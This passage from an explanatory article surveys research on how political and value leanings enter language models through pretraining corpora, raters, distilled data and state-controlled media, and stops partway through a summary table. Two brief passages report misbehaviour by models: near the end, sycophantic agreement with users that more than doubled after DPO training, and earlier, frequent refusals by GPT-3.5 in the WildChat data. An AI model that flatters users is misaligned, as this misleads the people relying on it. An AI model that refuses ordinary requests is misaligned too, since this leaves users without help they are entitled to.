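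The corpora are too large to analyze in full, so the researchers drew random samples. They went through each corpus once, randomly replacing documents in the sample so that every document had the same chance of being included. When they doubled the sample for an earlier OLMo corpus from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, the left-leaning share rose only from 4.1% to 4.3% and the right-leaning share from 1.5% to 1.6%.

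Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labeled each document left, right or neutral. A document counted as left or right if one model labeled it that way and the other labeled it neutral. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's took precedence. Most documents labeled neutral were not about politics.

| Data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Left-leaning share of the two |
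|---|---|---|
| Four pretraining corpora | 1.7 to 2.6 | 62% to 72% |
| OLMo 3 SFT data | 6.3 | 86% |
| OLMo 3 DPO data | 4.5 | 82% |

Political text is a small part of this material. On average, 5.4% of documents in the pretraining corpora were labeled left or right, compared with about 2.5% in the SFT and DPO data used for post-training. The political text in the post-training data is more one-sided than that in the pretraining corpora.

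Ceron and colleagues checked the two classifiers against American news articles that people with postgraduate training had rated.

| Classifier | Left-leaning articles it found | Right-leaning articles it found | Correct when it said "left" | Correct when it said "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 51% | 73% | 86% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 | 50% | 68% | 87% | 87% |

Both classifiers missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, mostly by labeling them neutral, so the true imbalance could be larger than the measured one. However, the test set had far more political articles than a web corpus does. Each classifier also labeled about a tenth of the neutral articles left or right. This error must be rarer on ordinary web pages, since only about 5% of them received either label. But when some 95% of documents are neutral, even a low error rate could account for a noticeable part of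 the apparently political text.

To check the main result without a classifier, the researchers counted pages from 94 American news outlets. In three of the corpora, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of those pages. This agrees with the main result but adds only limited support, because 74 of the 94 outlets were labeled left-leaning.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also tend to come from different sources. In the corpora of OLMo 2, the previous version, left-leaning documents came more often from established newspapers and right-leaning ones more often from blogs. The training data therefore contain many left-leaning arguments in edited journalism and many right-leaning ones in personal posts.

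Because a broad left or right label gives little information about views on particular issues, the researchers also classified each political document's stance on eight policy areas. The following shares, calculated from their counts for OLMo 2, exclude documents that took no side.

| Policy | Support in pretraining data | Support in SFT data | Support in DPO data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 80% | 97% | 95% |
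| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | 79% | 97% | 93% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| Law and order | 42% | 31% | 39% |

The pretraining text was fairly evenly divided on migration and on law and order. In OLMo 3's data, as in OLMo 2's, the average stance leaned the same way at every stage, and the SFT data were significantly more one-sided than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

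Filtering seems to have had little effect on these directions. The four pretraining corpora were filtered differently, yet their stances on the eight issues have an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The strength of the stances differed on some issues, especially foreign and economic policy.

Finally, the researchers compared the stances in the data with the models' answers on the same eight issues. Across seven pairs of a model and its data, the average correlation was 0.88. It was highest for OLMo 3 after SFT (0.96) and lowest for Pythia (0.66), which often failed to give a usable answer. The correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant.

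One would expect this if models absorb the opinions in their training text, but it does not prove that they do. Each correlation is based on only eight data points, so most are imprecise. For Falcon 2, the estimate is 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.98.

A more serious problem is that the corpora are so similar. OLMo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with RefinedWeb, so OLMo 3 must correlate with RefinedWeb at roughly 0.76 or more, even though RefinedWeb was made for a different model. A high correlation therefore cannot show which text a model got its stance from. Something else, such as the wording of the policy questions, could also push the data and the answers in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues therefore describe their result as an association. To establish a cause, someone would have to change the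 political text, retrain the model and see whether its answers change.

### Who rates the answers

Millions of people wrote the pretraining text, but far fewer have judged models' answers. The best-documented group worked on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI gave applicants a screening test and favored those who agreed with its researchers on matters such as which texts were sensitive. The researchers' views could therefore influence the ratings through the choice of raters.

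Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, none were over 64, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. They were far younger and better educated than the population of any of those countries. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but to save money OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one person. On a value-laden question, one contractor's preference could therefore be the only one the reward model learned from.

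To collect a broader range of judgments, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two related to their values, and two on something that people around them would disagree about. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can compare groups instead of only averaging their scores. But the conversations were in English and the participants came from an online research platform, so the sample still leaned toward Western and educated people. PRISM is a research dataset and doesn't include information about who rates answers for commercial assistants.

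Developers now publish less about their raters than OpenAI did in 2022. Anthropic's 2024 notice on model training lists the qualities that human reviewers look for but does not describe the reviewers. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) adds that the company finds these workers through data-work platforms and expects fair pay and conditions, but gives no breakdown by country, age or politics. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a current assistant's raters resemble its users. Knowing the raters' nationalities would not be enough to show whose values the ratings reflect, because raters also follow the company's instructions and can only choose among the answers they are given, which may be too similar to express different values.

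### Answers written by other models

In many cases, people no longer do this step. Writing thousands of good example answers is slow and expensive, so developers train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. Researchers at Stanford University made an early example, Alpaca, in 2023. They started with 175 tasks written by people, had an OpenAI model expand them into 52,000 requests with answers, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the result. Generating the examples cost less than $500. OpenAI had trained its model with human ratings, so its contractors' preferences could pass to Alpaca without Stanford hiring any raters.

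Models have also replaced many human raters. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, from 2022, a model compares two answers according to principles the developer wrote. For Tülu 3, an open collection of post-training data and methods from 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues gathered answers from many models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. The Allen Institute then used data from this project to train OLMo 2. A leaning in GPT-4o's judgments could therefore enter the training of another organization's model, and publishing the dataset would not by itself reveal it.

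This may help to explain why the post-training data in Ceron and colleagues' study are so one-sided. Among the political documents in OLMo 3's SFT and DPO data, one common topic has "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect" among its most typical words. An assistant uses such words when it declines a prejudiced request, and a classifier that treats concern for social justice as a sign of the left could well label the refusal left-leaning. If so, part of the imbalance comes from earlier assistants' safety training rather than from anyone's choice to add political argument. This is a conjecture, because the study did not separate model-written documents from human ones.

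Pretraining corpora also contain model-written text, which developers sometimes generate on purpose and crawlers sometimes pick up. Dodge and colleagues found machine-translated patents in C4, where Google's patent site was the largest single source, and expected the share of machine-generated text to grow. People have since posted many chatbot answers online. Web crawls now collect some of them as ordinary pages, and these answers reflect the judgments of the raters who shaped those chatbots.

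## How does learning to predict text give a model a leaning?

In pretraining, a model learns to give high probabilities to the text in its corpus. If the corpus is one-sided, the model predicts it best when its own output is one-sided to the same degree. The model can therefore acquire a leaning even though no developer tells it during pretraining which opinions are right.

### The loss that pretraining minimizes

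Training programs measure a model's errors with a number called the loss and adjust the model to reduce that number. At each point in a text, the loss in nats is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that probability was 1, the loss is 0. At 0.5 it is 0.69 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over the whole corpus.

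Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "The death penalty is", and that 70 continue with "wrong" and 30 with "just". A model that gives "wrong" the probability q and "just" the remaining 1 − q has an average loss of

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of "wrong" (q) | Loss on each of the 70 documents | Loss on each of the 30 documents | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
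| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The average loss is lowest when q is 0.7, the share of documents that say "wrong". Raising q to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.25 nats on each of those 70 documents but raises it by 1.10 nats on each of the other 30. The slope of L is zero only where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7.

The same reasoning applies to any number of possible endings. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, note that minimizing this loss is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corpus and the model, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the example, the divergence is 0.15 nats when q is 0.9 and zero when q is 0.7. In both cases, the remaining 0.61 nats of loss come from disagreement between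 the documents, which no model can remove.

Training a model only to predict text teaches it to reproduce the proportions of views in its training data without amplifying them. The model can still be biased relative to a reference population, because the people who wrote the documents may not share that population's views.

A program can begin to amplify a majority view when it uses the model's probabilities to write an answer. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, it will write "wrong" 70% of the time. If it always takes the most likely word, it will write "wrong" every time, so a 70% majority in the corpus becomes unanimous. Many programs have a setting, called temperature, that allows results in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises 70% to about 84%. Preference optimization can amplify a majority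 view further by changing the model's probabilities.

### How closely real training follows the proportions

Few researchers have tested proportional copying directly on opinions, but some have run controlled tests with facts and mathematics. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that copied the proportions would give the correct solution half the probability.

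In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 48.8% when all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, and 59.0% when the errors were random. Training had partly filtered out random errors but left a consistent falsehood about as probable as the truth. One false rule, constructed differently, was an exception and lost some probability, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

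A political outlook resembles a consistent rule more than random noise, because a person's view on one issue often helps predict their view on another. So although opinions differ from arithmetic mistakes, these results give little reason to expect pretraining to discard an outlook merely because the corpus also contains its opposite.

Conflicting facts in training data have a similar effect on models. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of invented people. Half of them had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the university they attended. A model trained on only one version became almost certain of its answer in its last layers, while a model trained on both became less certain there, as some probability moved to the competing answer.

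The style of training documents may also affect a model's leaning. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research in which models came to favor formal, well-written text with few spelling mistakes. None of these studies tested whether models also favor the opinions expressed in such text. If they do, a model could lean further left than the number of documents on each side would suggest, because left-leaning documents in the OLMo 2 corpora came more often from newspapers and right-leaning ones from blogs.

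### How context changes which writers the model imitates

A corpus has many authors, and the opening words of a text often reveal something about its author. Kang and colleagues therefore describe a base model as a mixture of writers. In their formula, the probability of a continuation u after a context c is

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The letter z stands for the writer's beliefs, goals and emotions, which the corpus does not label. The formula takes the probability that each kind of writer would continue with u, weights it by how likely that kind of writer is in this context, and adds up the results.

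In the death penalty example, suppose the 100 documents are 50 newspaper articles, 45 of which say "wrong", and 50 forum posts, 25 of which do. The best prediction for "wrong" is then 90% if the prompt is clearly the start of an article, 50% if it is clearly the start of a forum post, and 70% if it gives no clue. If the style makes an article 80% likely, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. A model can therefore show a strong leaning in one context and none in another without any change in its parameters.

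*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that a model would learn to infer what kind of person is writing because people's values stay fairly constant, even when their tone changes between work and friends, and knowing them makes the rest of the text easier to predict. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a model can continue accurately only if it has learned how Obama thinks and speaks. This account remains a hypothesis about what happens inside a model, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete it is.

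The language of a prompt is an especially strong clue. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model probably relies more on the evidence and framings common in the part of the corpus written in the prompt's language. The study tested nine models on 24 political issues and varied the prompts in four ways, including their language. The model's stance changed at least once in 98 of the 216 combinations of a model and an issue, and never changed in the other 118.

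*Clash of Languages* provides indirect evidence that the language effect comes from something the models share. It covers 11 models from five countries, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. Each model's pattern of positions across languages and topics correlated, on average, at 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten. Overlapping web corpora would produce such a similarity, but so could similar post-training.

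### Which parties' texts models predict best

Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss in nats, is easier to interpret than the loss itself. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always splits its probability evenly between two words, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 2. Unlike a questionnaire, perplexity doesn't require the model to answer questions, so it works on base models.

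Kang and colleagues tested whether base models learn the distribution of human writing. If they do, human text should be about as predictable to them as their own output. The researchers compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human text and their own output about equally well. The tuned models predicted their own output very well but human text much less well. This supports the idea that pretrained models copy human writing in general, but an average over all kinds of conversation could hide errors in how they copy political opinions.

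Lerner and Yvon used perplexity and related measures to test ten models on politicians' words. The models were the base and tuned versions of five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The texts came from three datasets covering 37 languages: party programs, debates in national parliaments, and speeches in the European Parliament. Longer texts are easier to predict because they provide more context, so for the programs and national debates the researchers selected texts of similar length from each party.

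In each of ten languages, researchers ranked five families of political parties by how well each model predicted the text of their programs. The best-predicted family in a language received four points and the worst none. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2.0 points.

| Party family | Average points, lowest to highest of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
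| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

The models predicted social democrats' text best and nationalists' worst, but they also predicted conservative programs better than those of parties to the left of the social democrats. The Portuguese results were far from a left-to-right order. In parliamentary speeches, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an average loss per speech of 521 bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats) for the Socialists, 539 for the Communists, 574 for the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda, 592 for the far-right Chega and 598 for Livre, a left-wing green party. In party programs, however, all ten models predicted Chega's text worst.

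The European Parliament data allow a more controlled comparison, because every sentence exists in the same 21 languages. The perplexities below are for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Group in the European Parliament, 2009–2011 | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Social democrats | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Greens and regionalists | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Liberals | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Center right | 17.8 | 20.4 |
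| Conservatives and reformists | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Eurosceptics | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 25.2 |

The two large mainstream groups, one on each side of the center, did best. The Eurosceptics, a small group, did nearly as well, so neither a left-right preference nor a group's size explains the whole pattern.

Instruction tuning raised every perplexity but barely changed how the eight groups ranked. The correlation between a base model's perplexities and those of its tuned version was 0.99, or 0.97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unequal treatment comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it.

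That conclusion is about how well a model predicts a party's words, not the stance it takes when a user asks for one. A model can predict a manifesto accurately and still argue against it. Unequal perplexity also doesn't necessarily mean that training went wrong. In the death penalty example, the model that copies the corpus exactly has a perplexity of 1.43 on the majority's ending and 3.33 on the minority's. Lerner and Yvon's standard of fairness, equal probability for every party, is therefore stricter than copying the corpus exactly.

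Perplexity also can't separate a party's opinions from its vocabulary, favorite subjects or style of speaking. Some speeches might have been easier to predict because they were in the models' training data. Whatever their cause, the differences matter for users, because when a base model gave low probability to a group's translated speeches, its tuned version generally translated that group worse. The correlations ranged from −0.57 to −0.95, depending on the model and the measure of translation quality, though each is based on only eight groups.

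### What happens when researchers add partisan text

Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and the stances in models' answers. This correlation does not establish a cause, but an experiment that changes the training text can show whether the data affects the answers.

In an early experiment of this kind, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), the researchers collected six corpora of similar size, three from news outlets and three from Reddit, with one left, one center and one right corpus from each source. They removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models. They then continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus and gave the resulting models the Political Compass test.

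RoBERTa fills in blanks, so the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response to the statement, and another model scored the response for agreement with it.

Left-leaning corpora generally made the models more left-wing or liberal, and right-leaning corpora made them more right-wing or conservative. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10, but most of the other shifts were small.

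| Text added to RoBERTa | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The versions of each model differed only in the text that the researchers added, so this is evidence that the text caused the changes in score. But the Political Compass is a crude measure. Reversing one answer can move the economic score by more than either average economic change in the table, though the social shift from Reddit text is harder to dismiss.

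When Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and repeated that text more often, the model stayed near the center on economic questions and far from either end of the social scale. They suggest that the original pretraining limits how far later text can shift a model's leaning.

The added text also affected tasks that do not ask for an opinion. After further training to detect hate speech, left-leaning versions of RoBERTa were generally better at recognizing hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, while right-leaning versions did relatively better on hatred of white people and men. The differences were mostly a few percentage points, but they show that a leaning can influence which posts a moderation system removes.

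### How state-controlled media reach a model

Feng and colleagues chose partisan text for an experiment, but governments can change what their citizens publish on a much larger scale. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies of whether that control affects language models. The studies are mostly about China, where the state scripts some news and selects other stories for wide distribution.

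The first study looked for such news in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, by comparing five-word sequences in its Chinese documents with collections of state-coordinated media. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The share was small overall but as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

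Many of the copies do not look like official news. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrases spreading through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary webpages. A developer who excluded the official sites would still collect some of the text.

Companies might filter this text out before training, so its presence in an open corpus doesn't prove that they train on it. The second study therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed the phrases 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the phrases were in their training data, but it doesn't show that the phrases changed the models' political answers.

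In the third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated documents and asked it about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After only 6,400 documents, its answer in Chinese was more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. If the documents had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. State-scripted news also had a larger effect than other Chinese text, so the result can't be explained by extra training in Chinese alone.

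In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority, the researchers report asking the original and retrained models in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. The retrained model answered that China is a democracy and that its socialist system fully reflects the people's will. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

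This study provides the causal evidence for the argument, but it probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in ordinary pretraining. The researchers caution that recently added text has more influence on a model. In a full corpus, the 6,400 documents would also be scattered among millions of others, some of which contradict them.

The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. In a blinded evaluation, nine annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The same pattern appeared when models rated answers to questions that real users had asked. It also extended to questions about Russia and North Korea.

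These audits show that answers change with the language, but they can't establish that state media are the reason, because Chinese and English text differ in many other ways and a developer's post-training may work differently in the two languages. The companies do not release their training data, so outsiders can't remove the state-coordinated documents, retrain a commercial model and see whether the gap disappears.

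The sixth study looked beyond China to 37 countries. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the researchers chose countries that are home to about 70% or more of a language's speakers, so each country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked about each government in the local language and in English, then compared the difference between the two sets of answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers were more favorable to the government than the English ones. Countries with a free press showed little difference, and in some the local-language answers were slightly less favorable.

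This result is correlational, as Waight and colleagues say. Countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth, in how much text they put online and in what people dare to write, and some of these differences could affect a model even if its training data contained no state-written news. Developers had retired most of the models in the original study by the time Nature published it, but the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and again found that answers in the local language favored those in power more where the media were less open.

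Good Authority reports no evidence that governments have tried to influence language models in this way. A state can write news to persuade its own citizens, and a model can pick up the slant years later because a crawler copied the pages. The researchers expect governments to try to influence models as more people rely on chatbots.

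## Is the leaning set in pretraining or in post-training?

Researchers disagree about which stage of training gives an assistant its leaning. Bladon and Bent argue that geopolitical bias comes from post-training and that most base models are close to neutral. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces differences in values back to the base models. The answer matters in practice because a developer can replace a set of example answers fairly easily, but changing the pretraining corpus requires retraining the whole model.

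### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared seven open base models with the chat versions their developers made from them. Three of the developers are Western (Mistral AI, Meta and Google) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). They gave each model short accounts of incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B insists that the incursion was deliberate. Bladon and Bent then asked which country acted more justifiably, and the model had to answer A or B.

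The researchers used 28 pairs of real countries and tested the models in English, French and Chinese. They swapped the order of the countries and asked which one had acted less justifiably, since a model that favors a country should then name the other one. The main results come from the 31 of 79 scenarios that passed this check in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

The scores below are log-odds for English prompts. Zero means no preference between China and the other country, and a positive score favors China.

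| Developer and model | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen went from almost no preference to favoring China by odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven shifts went toward what Bladon and Bent regard as the developer's side, and only Yi's went the other way.

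"The developer's side" is a loose description, because a model that moves against China does not necessarily move toward its developer's country. In English, the chat model from Mistral AI, a French company, scored −1.46 on favoring France. Its answers favored France only when it was prompted in French, with a score of +0.45. Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China.

Seven models are also too few to establish a pattern. If a coin toss decided the direction of each shift, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125), though a test that also used the size of the shifts gave p = 0.032.

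The Qwen result is more robust because it held when the wording changed and did not depend on politically charged topics. Among eight invented countries, Qwen most favored Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, and least favored Bretherland, whose name sounds English. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference by 56% on one question and 36% on the other.

The preference was much weaker when Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning first. Its log-odds fell to 0.84, and its final choices were almost evenly split, at +0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. The forced choice therefore shows a real difference between the base and chat models, but it is weaker evidence of how often a user would see Qwen take China's side.

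The harder problem is interpreting a base model's neutral score. Surveys of base models often fail, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test may miss a base model's preferences. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%. Qwen's gave them 99.8%, which Bladon and Bent take as a sign that the test worked. But a model that chooses by position would also answer A or B and get a neutral score of zero.

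Two of the base models may also reflect some post-training. GLM 4's base model was so unlike the other six that Bladon and Bent excluded it from their claim about neutral base models, suspecting that its training included instruction data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter and balance Qwen 2.5's pretraining data, and to write some of it. All seven models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently.

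### Which part of post-training changes the stance

Bladon and Bent could not tell which step of post-training caused the shifts, because the developers don't disclose enough. Bhatia and colleagues did the post-training themselves, so they could measure the models' stances during training. They started from four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified the stances in the free-text answers, and its labels matched the judgments of two of the researchers in 92 of 100 cases.

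The two datasets changed the same model's answers in different ways. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point but increased support for immigration by 15 points.

These changes match the stances in the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and in a sample of the neutral ones, 62% were refusals, which GPT-3.5 was known for. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples supported the topic in question. That isn't the same as a left-wing leaning, since supporting the death penalty also counts as support. Some of it may be the agreeable tone common in synthetic data. The people who compiled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the models learned the stances too.

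Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. On most topics, the models' stances barely changed. The researchers attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about immigration oppose a ban, training the model to prefer the politer one does little to change its stance. But training on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, raised support for climate action by 27 points.

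To test their explanation, the researchers had a model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they used DPO to train Llama 3 3B to prefer the supporting answers, its support for immigration rose by 53 points. When they trained it to prefer the opposing answers, its opposition rose by 46 points on immigration and 90 on abortion. Training on the same data with PPO, an algorithm often used for RLHF, left the immigration stance almost unchanged. Preference data can therefore reverse a stance if the paired answers take opposite sides on the issue, but the effect also depends on the algorithm.

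Evidence from other behaviors is mixed. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, describes versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash whose only post-training was SFT. Their results on safety tests closely resembled those of the finished products, although the researchers caution against applying this finding to other model families.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's bias toward harmless options stayed flat through SFT and jumped at the DPO stage. OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model that went through the same sequence of stages, showed no such jump. Its DPO data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's compared chat answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports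 that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. These results support Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that the contrast in the preference data matters, but they also show that ordinary preference data can change some behaviors a great deal.

Bhatia and colleagues compared SFT with preference optimization and called SFT the dominant influence on a model's values. Their experiment shows that fine-tuning data can move a stance. Because they did not study pretraining, it does not show how much of the final stance came from the base model.

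### "Love" and "freedom"

Researchers can look for that contribution in reward models. Developers usually build these from existing language models, so a reward model may keep some of the original model's values. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer.

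The researchers then compared how the models ranked words from a list that psychologists use for two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns a person's own goals and includes words like "success" and "skills", while communion concerns relationships and includes "friends" and "love". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model's highest-scoring answers were variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model's were variations of "Freedom".

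The difference is of medium size, and it is relative because Gemma-based and Llama-based models both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. On average, Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the list, and found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the base versions. They also searched for the words that most distinguished the two tuned models, using the score

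½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. The logarithms measure how much more likely the word is under Llama, and the average probability in front keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the result. If Llama gave a word a probability of 0.6 and Gemma gave it 0.1, the score would be 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63. Of some 85,500 vocabulary entries that the models share, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller tuned models from the two families.

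The researchers also trained their own reward models with the same data and settings but different starting models. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

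Christian and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google had already post-trained. Their experiment therefore shows that a reward model's starting point persists, but not which earlier stage produced the preference. The case for pretraining rests on the word probabilities in the two small base models. One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are also weak evidence of how a model would answer questions about immigration.

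### Other evidence for pretraining

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models, from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training. It compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences in pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for the stereotype appeared mostly in the first 7% of pretraining. It was stronger for pairs whose stereotyped words occurred together more often in the corpus, which suggests that the model learned it from those word patterns.

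Post-training had modest and inconsistent effects. For example, it strengthened stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 1B and weakened them by 9% in Llama 3.2 1B. Like perplexity, this measure works on base models, but it can't show how an assistant would answer a user who asked whether Italians are lazy.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closest to separating the two stages. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on both its own instruction data and the other's. Across 32 cognitive biases, the results grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source of the biases. They found the same pattern with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

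A typical bias on their list is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. That is a reasoning error, whereas people can reasonably disagree about immigration. The base models also differed in size and design as well as training text, so the experiment shows that the base model matters, but not that its training text is the reason.

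### The studies measure different things

| Study | What the researchers measured | Stage with the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
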